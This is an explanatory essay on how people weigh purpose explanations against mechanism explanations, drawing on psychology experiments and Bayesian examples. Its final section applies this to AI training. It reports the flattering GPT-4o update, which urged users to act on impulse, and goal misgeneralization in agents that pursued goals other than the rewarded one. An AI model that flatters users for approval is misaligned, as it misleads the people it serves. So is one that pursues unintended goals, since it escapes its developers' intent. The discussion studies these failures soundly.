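Kelemen and colleagues also defined causes broadly. One mother, when her child asked why she worked, said, "I work so that I can make money and because I like to work". The researchers counted the first half as a purpose and the second half as a cause, although both describe her motives. Her reply is an everyday example of giving two answers to one "why?", but many of the "causes" of people's behaviour may have been reasons such as liking to work, rather than mechanisms such as genes or circuits.

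The interviews may also have favoured causes. The researchers began by telling the mothers that the study was about children's questions on "why things happen" and "how things work", which might have made the mothers more likely to remember mechanisms. To check, Kelemen and colleagues analysed recordings of another child, Abe, whose father taped their conversations at home every week for about two years. Abe's parents also gave more causes than purposes in reply to ambiguous questions about living things (49% against 8%), artifacts (52% against 21%) and behaviour (37% against 24%). This makes it less likely that the mothers' memories produced the whole pattern, although Abe is only one child.

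Some of the mothers' purpose answers weren't really attempts to explain anything. Three mothers mentioned that questions about darkness came up when the child didn't want to go to bed or stop playing outside. A mother might then say that it gets dark because we have to sleep. She is answering what she heard as a complaint about bedtime, and presumably doesn't think that bedtime causes the sunset.

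The kind of thing being asked about is only one clue to what "why?" means. Listeners also consider whether the question is about a feature or an event, what it contrasts with, and why this person is asking it now. The percentages from Joo's first experiment are good evidence about strangers' curious questions about features, but we shouldn't expect them to hold for every why-question about an animal or a tool.

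### Two kinds of "how"

"How?" is ambiguous as well. "How did the leaves get there?" asks for the origin mechanism, and "How do leaves work?" asks for the working mechanism. In *What is a 'mechanism'?*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) ran two online experiments, with 100 adults each, to test whether people care about this difference.

Participants watched 12 short animations of animals, artifacts and non-living natural things. One showed an owl that can turn its head almost all the way round. In the first experiment, participants chose whether they would rather know how the twisting works or how the owl's neck came to exist. In the second, new participants read two explanations of roughly the same length and chose the more informative one. The explanation of how the twisting works was that the bones in the neck have large openings, so veins and arteries can slide through without breaking. The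 explanation of how the neck came to exist was that the openings grew larger as the bones grew, and the veins and arteries then grew through them.

In both experiments, people preferred the working mechanism for animals, artifacts and non-living natural things. In the first experiment, the preference was weaker for non-living natural things than for the other two. In the second, it was weakest for artifacts.

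The animations probably made people more likely to choose working mechanisms, because each one showed something happening, which makes a viewer wonder how it happens. The choice about the owl was also uneven, because one question was about the remarkable twisting and the other was only about where the neck came from. "How did owls come to be able to twist their necks?" would have been a fairer alternative. People seem to distinguish the two kinds of mechanism, but these experiments don't show that they would prefer a working mechanism for a still object, such as a pointed rock.

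Joo and colleagues think the distinction could settle an old disagreement. Some psychologists report that people love purpose explanations, while others report that people especially value knowing mechanisms. The first group has often compared purposes with origin mechanisms, like the bits that piled up to form Kelemen's rock. The second group has tended to use working mechanisms, such as a pump that pushes cooling liquid through a refrigerator's pipes. If people find working mechanisms more informative, both groups could be right about the explanations they used. Joo and colleagues add that working mechanisms sometimes do better against purpose explanations too, citing their longer 2021 paper, *Understanding 'How'*.

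Their sorting of the older studies isn't always convincing. They treat the statement that the mononykus had a long tail "because its feathers were big and stuck out from behind its body" as an origin mechanism, reasoning that the feathers first grew and then stuck out. But the statement describes what the tail was made of, not how it grew, so it could just as easily be a poor working mechanism as a poor origin mechanism. Perhaps people preferred the purpose explanation simply because the other one was so uninformative.

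The distinction is more useful for understanding when a purpose and a mechanism answer different questions. A leaf's mechanism is how it uses light to make sugar, and its purpose is what making sugar does for the tree. These two answers are easy to combine. Joo and colleagues (2020) write that mechanism explanations generally describe how a thing's parts fit together, while purpose explanations describe how the thing fits into a wider picture. That is close to Cummins's view of functions.

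The mechanisms that produced a trait are less separate from its purpose. On Wright's analysis, a purpose explanation is partly an account of how the trait came to be there. Joo and colleagues point out that an animal's feature has at least two origins, its growth from the embryo and its evolution. How a leaf grows from a bud is a different question from what leaves are for. But a full account of how leaves evolved has to include the fact that catching light helped plants survive, so it also explains what leaves are for.

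The idea that "why?" can mean two different questions doesn't explain every case in which people accept both answers. The two answers about the lemurs' large eyes describe parts of the same evolutionary history, so people could accept both even if they took "why?" to mean only "how did the eyes come about?"

An explanation of how a feature works normally can't show that the feature arose by accident, because it leaves out the past. An explanation of how the feature came about can, as when Sally enlarges her caves by mistake. We should therefore expect people to accept a purpose more reliably alongside an explanation of how something works than alongside one of how it came about. Lombrozo and Carey's experiments can't confirm this, because all their mechanism answers were about origins.

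## When does knowing the mechanism weaken the purpose explanation?

People sometimes become less confident that something has a purpose after they learn how it came about. Psychologists have an account of when this should happen, which they developed for ordinary causes. Suppose a woman installs new sprinklers and finds her lawn wet the next morning. She concludes that the sprinklers worked, then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less sure. Rain doesn't stop sprinklers from working, but it explains the wet grass, which was her only evidence that they had worked.

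*When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) uses a similar case to introduce discounting. It credits the standard explanation to the social psychologist Harold Kelley, who proposed in 1972 that people have general impressions of how causes combine. If people think either of two causes would be enough, once they know one was present, they no longer need the other to explain what happened. So whether a mechanism explanation weakens a purpose explanation should depend on how people think the two are linked.

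### A hollow in a rock

An invented example shows how much the link matters. A walker finds a bowl-shaped hollow in a rock. Perhaps somebody wanted the rock to hold water for sheep (the purpose), or perhaps dripping water wore the hollow (the mechanism). Suppose each is true of 20% of the rocks in the area, and water is just as likely to drip on a rock whether or not anybody wants a basin there. Suppose also that either one is enough to produce a hollow and nothing else produces one.

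A rock then lacks a hollow only if both causes are absent, so the chance of a hollow is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Every rock that somebody wanted as a basin has a hollow, so when the walker sees one, the probability that somebody wanted a basin rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.56. Then a geologist shows that water dripped on this rock for centuries. The dripping alone guaranteed a hollow, so the hollow is no longer evidence that anybody wanted a basin, and the probability returns to 0.2.

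Suppose instead that the rock is in a desert where only a chisel can make a hollow. There is a 20% chance that somebody wants a basin. The rock has a 90% chance of being chiselled if somebody does and a 10% chance if nobody does, perhaps because a builder tests the stone. The total chance of chiselling is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so once the walker sees the hollow, the probability that somebody wanted a basin is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. Finding chisel marks doesn't change this probability, because the walker could already tell from the hollow that somebody had used a chisel.

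When a mechanism is enough to produce the hollow by itself, one formula covers both places:

odds of the purpose, once the mechanism is known = starting odds × (chance of the mechanism if the purpose is present ÷ chance of the mechanism if it is absent)

The starting odds in favour of the purpose are 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. Dripping is equally likely with or without the purpose, so the odds stay at one to four. Chiselling is nine times as likely with the purpose, so the odds become nine to four. The table adds two variations.

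| Mechanism | Its chance if somebody wants a basin | Its chance if nobody does | Probability of the purpose after seeing the hollow | After learning the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping, unrelated to the purpose | 20% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Dripping under cliffs, where people rarely put basins | 5% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Chiselling, the only way to get a hollow | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
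| Chiselling, where frost also hollows 10% of unchiselled rocks | 90% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Some researchers call a return to the starting probability "explaining away" and reserve "discounting" for a fall below it, as happens with the dripping under cliffs. Psychologists have disagreed about whether going below the starting point is rational, but the arithmetic shows that it can be if the mechanism tends to occur where the purpose is absent. In a 1995 analysis described by Khemlani and Oppenheimer, Morris and Larrick identified four things that determine how far belief should fall: how likely the causes are to occur together, how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, and how many possible causes there are.

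The last row shows that learning a mechanism can also strengthen a purpose explanation. In Liquin and Lombrozo's example, a peacock's fanned feathers don't look obviously suited to mating, but someone who learns how the courtship display spread among the bird's ancestors has good reason to accept that peacocks fan their feathers to attract mates. By contrast, learning why earthworms came to tunnel weakens the idea that they do it to aerate the soil.

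### Do people discount when they should?

People don't always discount, and some experiments have made discounting look more common than it is. The psychologist John McClure argued in a 1998 review that this was partly because of the usual method. Participants explained a person's behaviour on a single scale running from the person to the situation, so they couldn't give more weight to one without giving less to the other. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report that many of the discounting effects disappear when researchers remove this problem, although discounting also appears in studies designed to avoid it. The problem is worse when children have to choose between a purpose and a mechanism for a pointy rock, because they can't accept both.

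People might also discount a cause when they shouldn't. In one experiment in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, participants who learned that one cause had definitely influenced an event thought it less likely that another possible cause had also influenced it. The proposed explanation is a "principle of minimal causation", according to which people look for causes until they have just enough to produce the event, then ignore or dismiss the rest.

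If people reason about purposes in this way, they could discount a purpose even in the desert example. Chiselling is enough to make a hollow, so someone who stops at that explanation may dismiss the idea that a shepherd wanted a basin, even though chisel marks are no evidence against it. Most mechanism explanations could have this effect, because they usually describe a cause that looks sufficient by itself. But the tendency to discount shrank when participants were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with their own discounting. So some of it may come from stopping too early rather than from a considered belief that the other cause was absent.

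"Discounting" can also mean two things. The woman with the sprinklers doubts whether they came on, which Khemlani and Oppenheimer call discounting a cause's likelihood. Someone else might be certain that they came on and still give them less credit for the wet lawn, which is discounting the cause's strength. Khemlani and Oppenheimer note that nearly all theories since Kelley's have ignored the difference.

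Kelley's argument explains why people doubt a cause they can't see, but not why they would doubt one they know about. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Spellman and Kincannon (2001) in which two people independently shoot the same enemy, one in the head and one in the heart. Some participants learned that either shot alone would have killed him, and others that he died only because both hit. Participants called both shooters causes in each version, and gave the shooters higher causal ratings and longer prison sentences when either shot alone would have been enough.

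That result affects how we should interpret Lombrozo and Carey's stories, where participants read about the mechanism and often the purpose as well. Participants who read that Sally enlarged her caves for the echoes didn't have to infer that she wanted echoes. Most of them accepted both explanations, which is good evidence that people can credit two known causes at once. But it is little evidence of what happens when people must infer a purpose from the thing itself, as the walker does.

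### Heussen's result for artifacts

In *When functions and causes compete* (2010), Daniel Heussen tested purpose explanations against mechanism explanations. Earlier research on explanation had dealt mostly with events, such as a lawn getting wet. In *Ways of Explaining Properties*, Heussen and Hampton had pointed out that psychologists paid little attention to how people explain lasting properties. They had asked ten people to complete sentences of the form "Xs have p because…" for 45 properties. Purposes and mechanisms both often explain such properties, for example a knife's sharpness.

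*Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) reports Heussen's finding that people discounted purpose explanations in favour of mechanism explanations, but only for artifacts. This is surprising if people reason as in the desert example. People usually make an artifact in a certain way because of its purpose, so the mechanism should be much more likely when the purpose is present. Learning that a grinder sharpened a knife gives no reason to doubt that the knife is sharp for cutting.

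Minimal causation could explain the result, though this is a guess. "A worker ground the edge" sounds like a complete account of why a knife is sharp, whereas "a gene causes the speckles" leaves people wondering why the plant has that gene, so they might stop looking for further explanation sooner with the knife. Another guess is that Heussen's participants never doubted that knives are for cutting and only gave the purpose less credit once they had a mechanism.

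Lombrozo and Gwynne consider it an open question whether such competition extends to living things and to other kinds of reasoning. They also warn that the few items in their own experiments can hardly represent a whole domain, so an apparent difference between artifacts and organisms may come from the particular items. The same caution applies to a difference one study found between artifacts and everything else. Heussen's result is a reason to doubt that purpose and mechanism explanations are always compatible, but it is not enough to show that artifacts are a special case.

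The hollow rock would allow a cleaner test. Everyone would first estimate how likely it was that somebody wanted a basin, and then one group would learn about the dripping and another about the chisel marks. If people follow the arithmetic, only the group that learns about the dripping should lower its estimate. If both groups lower it equally, people are treating any sufficient mechanism as a rival to the purpose explanation, whatever its link to the purpose.

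### Competition for attention

People can also give a purpose less weight because they are thinking about the mechanism instead. Lombrozo and Gwynne describe an earlier experiment by Lombrozo about invented flowers called holings. Chemicals called brom compounds make a holing bend over as it grows, which lets field mice spread its pollen. Participants explained why holings bend, then judged which of two mystery flowers was more likely to be a holing, one with brom compounds or one with a bending stem. Those who had explained the bending by the chemicals favoured the flower with the chemicals, while those who had explained it by pollination favoured the one with the bending stem.

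Both groups had read about the chemicals and the mice, but they disagreed about what mattered. Those who relied on the bending stem had learned nothing that counted against the chemicals. In their second experiment, Lombrozo and Gwynne shifted what people relied on by showing them sample explanations. People who saw purpose explanations gave more of them and made more predictions based on shared purposes, and the samples had about as much effect when they came from a different domain.

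People can show this kind of competition without giving up either belief. Someone who has just been thinking about genes may mention the gene and rate the purpose as less interesting, then do the reverse an hour later. A researcher who measured only how satisfying people found the purpose explanation could easily mistake this shift for a loss of belief.

### God, science and witchcraft

In religious belief, the two kinds of explanation sometimes compete and sometimes combine. In *Science and God* (2009), Preston and Epley measured people's automatic reactions to God and to science. When the researchers described scientific theories as poor explanations, people reacted less favourably to science and more favourably to God. In their other experiment, people who used God as an explanation then reacted less favourably to science. Preston and Epley proposed that God and science compete because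 each can serve as an ultimate explanation.

The study measured how people felt about God and science in general, not whether they thought a particular explanation was true. A person can feel warmer towards God after hearing that a theory is weak and still believe the theory as much as before. God is a possible cause of the universe as well as a source of purposes for it, so the competition may be between two causes, like the sprinklers and the rain.

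People often combine natural and supernatural explanations instead. Legare and colleagues (2012), in *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development*, reviewed research on how children and adults in several cultures explain illness, death and the origin of species. They distinguished three ways of combining the two:

- In target-dependent thinking, people use each explanation for a different aspect of the event or in a different situation.
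- In synthetic thinking, people accept both without working out how they fit together.
- In integrated thinking, people join them in one causal account. For example, someone may believe that a virus made a man ill and that witchcraft put him in its way.

Integrated thinking has the same structure as the desert example. The witchcraft works through the infection, so a positive blood test doesn't count against witchcraft. In target-dependent thinking, the two explanations can answer different questions, so they don't have to compete. In synthetic thinking, people can hold both explanations without a clear idea of how they are linked.

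Accepting both explanations isn't always a sign that a person has reconciled them. Keil's chapter in *Conjunctive Explanations* gives an example of an unnoticed conflict. Many college-educated adults say that winter comes because the earth is further from the sun. When asked what season it is in Australia during the North American winter, they immediately answer "summer", and often gasp as they notice the problem. Keil thinks such conflicts can go unnoticed for years because most people's explanations are fragments, and people rarely think about the conflicting parts together.

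Knowing about natural selection can weaken one purpose explanation and support another. Keil quotes Richard Dawkins's view that before Darwin it would have been irrational not to believe that living things had a designer, though Keil thinks this is unfair to earlier sceptics such as David Hume. Once people know that selection could have produced eyes without a designer, the fit between eyes and seeing is weaker evidence that a creator intended eyes for that purpose. But selection supports the claim that eyes are there because they see, since it favoured eyes because they let animals see.

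### Why the means often don't matter

People may also feel little need to choose between the two explanations because the same purpose can be achieved in different ways. William James's Romeo, for example, would dig a tunnel to Juliet if he couldn't climb the wall. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that this can make "to reach Juliet" a better explanation of what he does than a description of his muscles.

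The formula for the rocks makes this more exact. Romeo is much more likely to climb the wall if he wants to see Juliet than if he doesn't, and the same is true of digging a tunnel. If his goal raises the probability of each by about the same ratio, learning which he did doesn't change the probability that he had that goal. But learning that a crowd swept him into her garden weakens the purpose explanation, because that could easily have happened to someone who didn't want to see her. So the purpose is independent of the means only among means that the purpose made likely.

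This independence limits what a purpose explanation can explain. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* discusses an objection, going back to Hempel, that if several traits would do the same job, the job can't explain why an animal has one rather than another. Camouflage may explain why fawns have a coat that hides them, but if stripes would hide them equally well, it doesn't explain why they have spots. The paper argues that accounts based on a trait's history, such as Wright's, don't escape the problem. An account of which variations occurred in the fawn's ancestors, and how its coat develops, could explain the spots. In such cases the mechanism explains something the purpose doesn't, which is a reason to want both explanations.

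### What counts as a cause

In her 2010 experiments, Lombrozo found that people apply different standards for what counts as a cause when they think about purposes than when they think about mechanisms. Philosophers have two main views of causes. In one view, a cause is something the effect wouldn't have happened without. In the other, a cause must have a physical connection to the effect, such as transferring a force to it.

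Dependence and physical connection usually occur together, but philosophers have found cases where they don't. In one, called double prevention, a gunman fires at a politician and a bodyguard rushes to block the bullet. A bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard, and the politician dies. The death depends on the bystander, because the bodyguard would otherwise have stopped the bullet, but nothing passed from the bystander to the politician. In another case, two gunmen fire and one bullet arrives first. That bullet is physically connected to the death, but the victim would have died without it.

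Earlier experiments on double prevention had produced conflicting results. In one, someone removed a barrier, which let a marble hit a coin, and most people denied that this person had caused the coin to land heads. In another, someone removed a barrier in front of a train, which then knocked over a house of cards, and people rated this person's causal role above 6 out of 7 on average. The experiments differed in several ways, so it was unclear why people's judgments differed.

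Lombrozo suggested that what people call a cause depends partly on which kind of explanation they have in mind. When her participants thought of an event in terms of purposes, they called something a cause if the outcome depended on it, and cared relatively little about whether the two were physically connected. When they thought in terms of mechanisms, both dependence and physical connection mattered. The pattern appeared across stories about people, artifacts and biological traits, including one about shrimp that reflect ultraviolet light.

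So thinking about mechanisms adds a requirement without replacing the one that purposes already meet. This may explain why people can move between the two kinds of explanation without contradiction. It may also explain how a mechanism could weaken some purpose explanations more than others, although nobody has tested this. A fawn's camouflage works by double prevention, since the spots stop predators from preventing the fawn from growing up and having spotted young. A lemur's large eyes work more directly, by helping it get food. If people who are thinking about mechanisms want a direct connection, they might hesitate more to accept a purpose explanation for the camouflage than for the eyes.

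People who think about purposes may also accept a mechanism without understanding it. Liquin and Lombrozo cite Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010), who found that prompting people to think about functions made them overestimate even more how well they understood how things work. A person who knows little about a clock's circuit may therefore say that both explanations of the clock are true, having hardly tested whether they conflict.

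### How the three conditions might prevent discounting

The arithmetic may explain why each of the three proposed conditions could help people accept both explanations. This is an inference from separate lines of research, because the experiments on those conditions didn't measure people's belief in a purpose before and after they learned the mechanism.

The causal condition has the clearest effect. If a function helped cause a trait, the mechanism is usually part of how it did so, as chiselling is in the desert example. Lemurs with large eyes are more likely to leave extra offspring if large eyes help them catch bugs, so learning that they left extra offspring supports the purpose explanation. An accident breaks this link. The fact that large caves echo did not make Sally more likely to enlarge hers by mistake, and most participants who read that story accepted the mistake as an explanation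 but rejected the echoes.

A designer is a familiar link between a purpose and a mechanism, but having a designer in mind doesn't guarantee that the two fit together. The fit depends on how likely the mechanism would be if the designer had that purpose. The shepherd supports the chiselling explanation but competes with the dripping one. Similarly, someone who believes that a creator guided evolution sees natural selection as part of the creator's plan, while someone who sees selection and a creator as alternatives may give up one for the other. Heussen's result for artifacts is another reason not to assume that a designer makes the two fit, because people connect artifacts with designers more readily than they do anything else.

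The implicit question can remove the competition between purpose and mechanism even when the causes aren't linked, because the two explanations may answer different questions. Suppose the walker asks how the hollow holds water and learns that the rock isn't porous. That mechanism doesn't explain why there is a hollow, so it can't replace the purpose explanation, and a 0.56 probability that somebody wanted a basin should stay about the same. An explanation that dripping water wore the hollow would compete with the purpose, unless "it's for watering sheep" only describes how shepherds use the hollow now.

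## What do these findings predict for AI systems shaped by training?

People can ask what a chatbot's habit of flattery is for and how it came about, just as they can about a fawn's spots. Chatbots are a revealing case because companies build them deliberately, yet an automatic process produces many of their habits. The experiments described so far used stories about caves, gophers and lemurs, so any prediction about AI is an extrapolation that depends on how closely training resembles the histories in those stories.

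### How training works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that set how strongly the parts of the program affect one another. A large model has more than 100 billion parameters, too many for engineers to choose one by one, so they choose a way to score the model's outputs, and training automatically adjusts the parameters to improve the scores.

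*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts the next word of a passage that somebody has written. Software compares the prediction with the actual word, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual word more probable in that context.

Companies then train the model further to make it a better assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

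An invented example shows what such updates can do. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its replies and is frank in the rest. Users approve of 60% of the flattering replies and 50% of the frank ones. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by the ratio of those approval rates, which is 1.2. (Real updates are more complicated.) The odds start at one to nine, so after *n* rounds:

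odds of flattery = (1/9) × 1.2ⁿ

Flattery makes up 41% of replies after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. If users had approved of both kinds of reply equally, flattery would have stayed at 10%.

This history meets both of Wright's clauses. Approval is a consequence of flattery, and flattery became common because it led to approval. The flattery therefore has a consequence etiology, much like the lever-pressing of a rat whose earlier presses brought food. The arithmetic matches a standard model of natural selection, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates with long beaks spreading among finches. If a proportion *p* of the birds have long beaks and the advantage of a long beak is *s*, the proportion grows by *sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *sp*) each generation. With *s* = 0.2, this is exactly the rule for the flattering chatbot.

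Pretraining is different because it scores a model on how well it matches a text, not on how a reader reacts. A pretrained model may produce compliments because people give compliments in the passages it learned from. Those people may have wanted to please somebody, so pleasing readers is indirectly part of the history, but pretraining would have reinforced the compliments just as much if they had annoyed every reader.

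Training can also produce habits that it doesn't directly reward. Suppose flattering replies tend to be longer, and users don't care about length. If training makes flattery more common, it will make long replies more common too. Long replies may also help people who are learning English, but this benefit did not contribute to making the replies long. The benefit is like the echoes in the story where Sally enlarges her caves by mistake, so people who know the replies' history should mostly reject the explanation "because long replies help learners".

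### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy include users' approval, but they don't establish how much it contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account from 2 May is more cautious. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI thought this feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed other things, including how the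 model used fresher data and its memory of the user. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

That phrase suggests that the model already had some tendency to flatter before the thumbs-up reward was added. The best test of the reward's role would be to repeat the training without it and see whether the flattery disappears, but neither statement mentions such a test. "It flattered people because flattery won their approval" is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the update.

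Approval may also have mattered after training. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy then and launched the update because of the users' response.

If approval did reinforce the flattery, the case closely resembles the gopher story, in which Fred copies a popular feature without knowing why customers like it. One difference is that OpenAI's developers were against flattery. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for how models should behave discourage it. So someone who accepts a purpose only when a designer intended it should reject a purpose for the flattery at least as firmly as one for the gophers' claws.

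Assuming that approval did play this role, the flattery has three explanations:

- The purpose explanation is that the model flattered people because flattery won their approval.
- The origin mechanism is that training made replies more likely if they resembled ones that users had approved of, while the main reward signal did less to hold flattery back.
- The working mechanism is that, when somebody typed a message, the model's parameters gave high probabilities to the words of a flattering reply.

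The purpose is part of the origin mechanism, as it was for the lemurs' eyes, so the two explanations are easy to combine. The working mechanism gives no reason to doubt the purpose either, but it explains very little. A better explanation would identify the patterns inside the model that respond to, say, a user's hopes for a business plan, and show how they make praise more likely.

### Three things "its purpose" can mean

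A person who says that the flattery was *for* winning approval might mean that the developers wanted approval, that training rewarded it, or that the model itself was pursuing it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful", but it rewarded approval, among other things, and people sometimes approve of replies that are none of these.

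A system can also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program, or "agent", to play. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

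The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Moving right had always led to the coin in training, and it was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

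*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the original experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a lot.

Success alone can be misleading evidence of a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate doesn't show that it was looking for the coin.

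| System | What the developers intended | What training rewarded | What the system seemed to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after the update | Useful, supportive and respectful replies | Several things, including users' approval | Unknown |
| CoinRun agent | Getting the coin | Getting the coin | Reaching the right-hand end |
| Agent that uses keys to open chests | Opening chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys |

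The agent in the last row also comes from Langosco and colleagues. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

"Seemed to pursue" is a fairly modest claim here. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour is easier to predict by assuming it maximizes some reward than by treating it as a device with no aim, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. More than one goal may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

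On Wright's analysis, "the agent runs right because that gets the coin" correctly explains the agent's habit, even when it runs straight past a coin. The habit developed because running right led to the coin in training. But the sentence is false as a description of what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, a fawn's spots are for hiding from predators, whether or not the fawn ever tries to hide.

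So people can accept a purpose explanation of an AI system's behaviour without attributing a goal to the system, and the explanation can be true even if the system has no such goal. Similarly, most of Lombrozo and Carey's participants accepted a purpose for the lemurs' eyes without thinking that the lemurs had wanted large eyes.

Finding out whether the updated GPT-4o pursued approval would require a test like moving the coin. A researcher could tell the model that a certain user always gives flattery a thumbs-down. A model that pursues approval should then flatter that user less, while one that only has a habit of flattering might keep doing it. But a franker answer wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might just be following what sounds like an instruction.

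### Does training give behaviour a function?

Some philosophers think training can give parts of an AI system functions, much as evolution gives functions to organs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models undergo a form of artificial selection, so a set of parameters has the function of doing whatever reduced the model's errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière were less sure in 2023 that training involves the right kind of selection, but noted that on some theories learning is enough to give parts functions.

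In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as a history of selection. They think the case is clearest when developers train a chatbot to be accurate, because the internal states that help it give true answers tend to persist. They are more tentative about pretraining. Their best example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. It develops internal states that track the board because tracking the board improves its predictions.

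Arthur argues that selection doesn't need a population. He is answering the objection that natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce, whereas training usually modifies a single model. He imagines a lock with 23 wheels of letters that opens on one phrase. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, opening it takes about ten minutes. The lock never reproduces, but each success is kept and built on, which Arthur calls cumulative selection. He argues that neural networks, including language models, go through it too. Training changes parameters a lot when they perform badly and only a little when they perform well, so good settings last longer.

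A harder objection is that mutations happen regardless of whether they are useful, while training calculates which changes would improve the score. Arthur compares training with selective breeding, but the comparison is inexact because breeders still have to wait for chance to supply the variations they choose from. He also says he included neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

The mathematics doesn't settle the matter. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a result by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, who found that natural selection and the usual method of adjusting parameters share one general form:

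Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the system, *f* is a force that pushes it in some direction, *M* determines how strongly the system responds in each direction, *b* is a bias and ξ is random noise. Natural selection and training both have this form, though their terms differ. But Newton's method, a procedure for finding numerical solutions, also has this form, and nobody thinks the digits of a solution have functions, so sharing the equation is not enough to show that something has functions.

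Variation doesn't have to be random to meet Wright's condition, since even deliberate design can meet it. In one respect, reinforcement learning fits the condition better than natural selection does, because it avoids Cummins's objection that selection only filters organisms that already have their traits. Training changes the individual model, so past approval can explain why *this* model flatters people. OpenAI's decision to launch the update only selected a model that was already trained, so it helps explain why the public got a flattering model, but not why the model was flattering.

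Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a different doubt, about whether training can connect a model's internal states to the world. A frog whose fly detector goes off at shadows will go hungry, so flies themselves shaped the detector. A language model never deals with flies, though human raters do, and Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows its connection to the world from those raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) anticipate this objection, pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others.

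That is a good reply about where a model's information comes from, but Cojocariu's objection still matters for what training rewards. If raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, training rewards both. The model's answers then have the function of seeming true to raters, and they have the function of being true only to the extent that raters can tell the difference. The objection has much less force against the purpose explanation of flattery, because users and raters supply approval directly.

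Under other theories, the flattery might not have a function. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini argue that a trait can have a function without a history of selection. For example, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar seems to have a function immediately, before selection has acted on it. They define biological functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival, reproduction and helping others. They don't discuss AI, but if a chatbot's functions depend on what it contributes to people's goals, flattery that leads users into bad decisions has no function, no matter how much approval it won in training.

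### Testable predictions

These disputes are about which functions training really confers. The three conditions instead predict which explanations people will accept, and four experiments could test those predictions. All four could use the same basic story, in which a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, flattering replies get better ratings, and the chatbot comes to flatter people more. Participants would then say yes or no to several answers to "Why does the chatbot flatter people?" These would include "because flattery wins users' approval", an answer about the mechanism, and an answer that is true but irrelevant.

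Afterwards, participants should say whether the developers wanted the flattery, whether the ratings made it more common, and whether the chatbot itself wants approval. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell which kind of purpose they had accepted.

An experiment would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as big as the one in the gopher experiment (from 58% to 81%), and about 270 in each group to detect a rise half that size. If a smaller experiment found no difference, that would be weak evidence against any of these predictions.

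Telling people that the developers intended the flattery to win approval should make them accept the purpose more often than telling them that the developers didn't notice it. Only naming the company should have little effect, because naming Fred didn't make his gophers' claws any more intentional. People accepted purposes at similar rates for breeding and natural selection, so if training works like the other processes in these experiments, the developers' intention should matter less to people who already understand training. If their intention matters as much to machine-learning engineers as to everyone else, that would count against the idea that a designer mainly supplies a familiar pattern.

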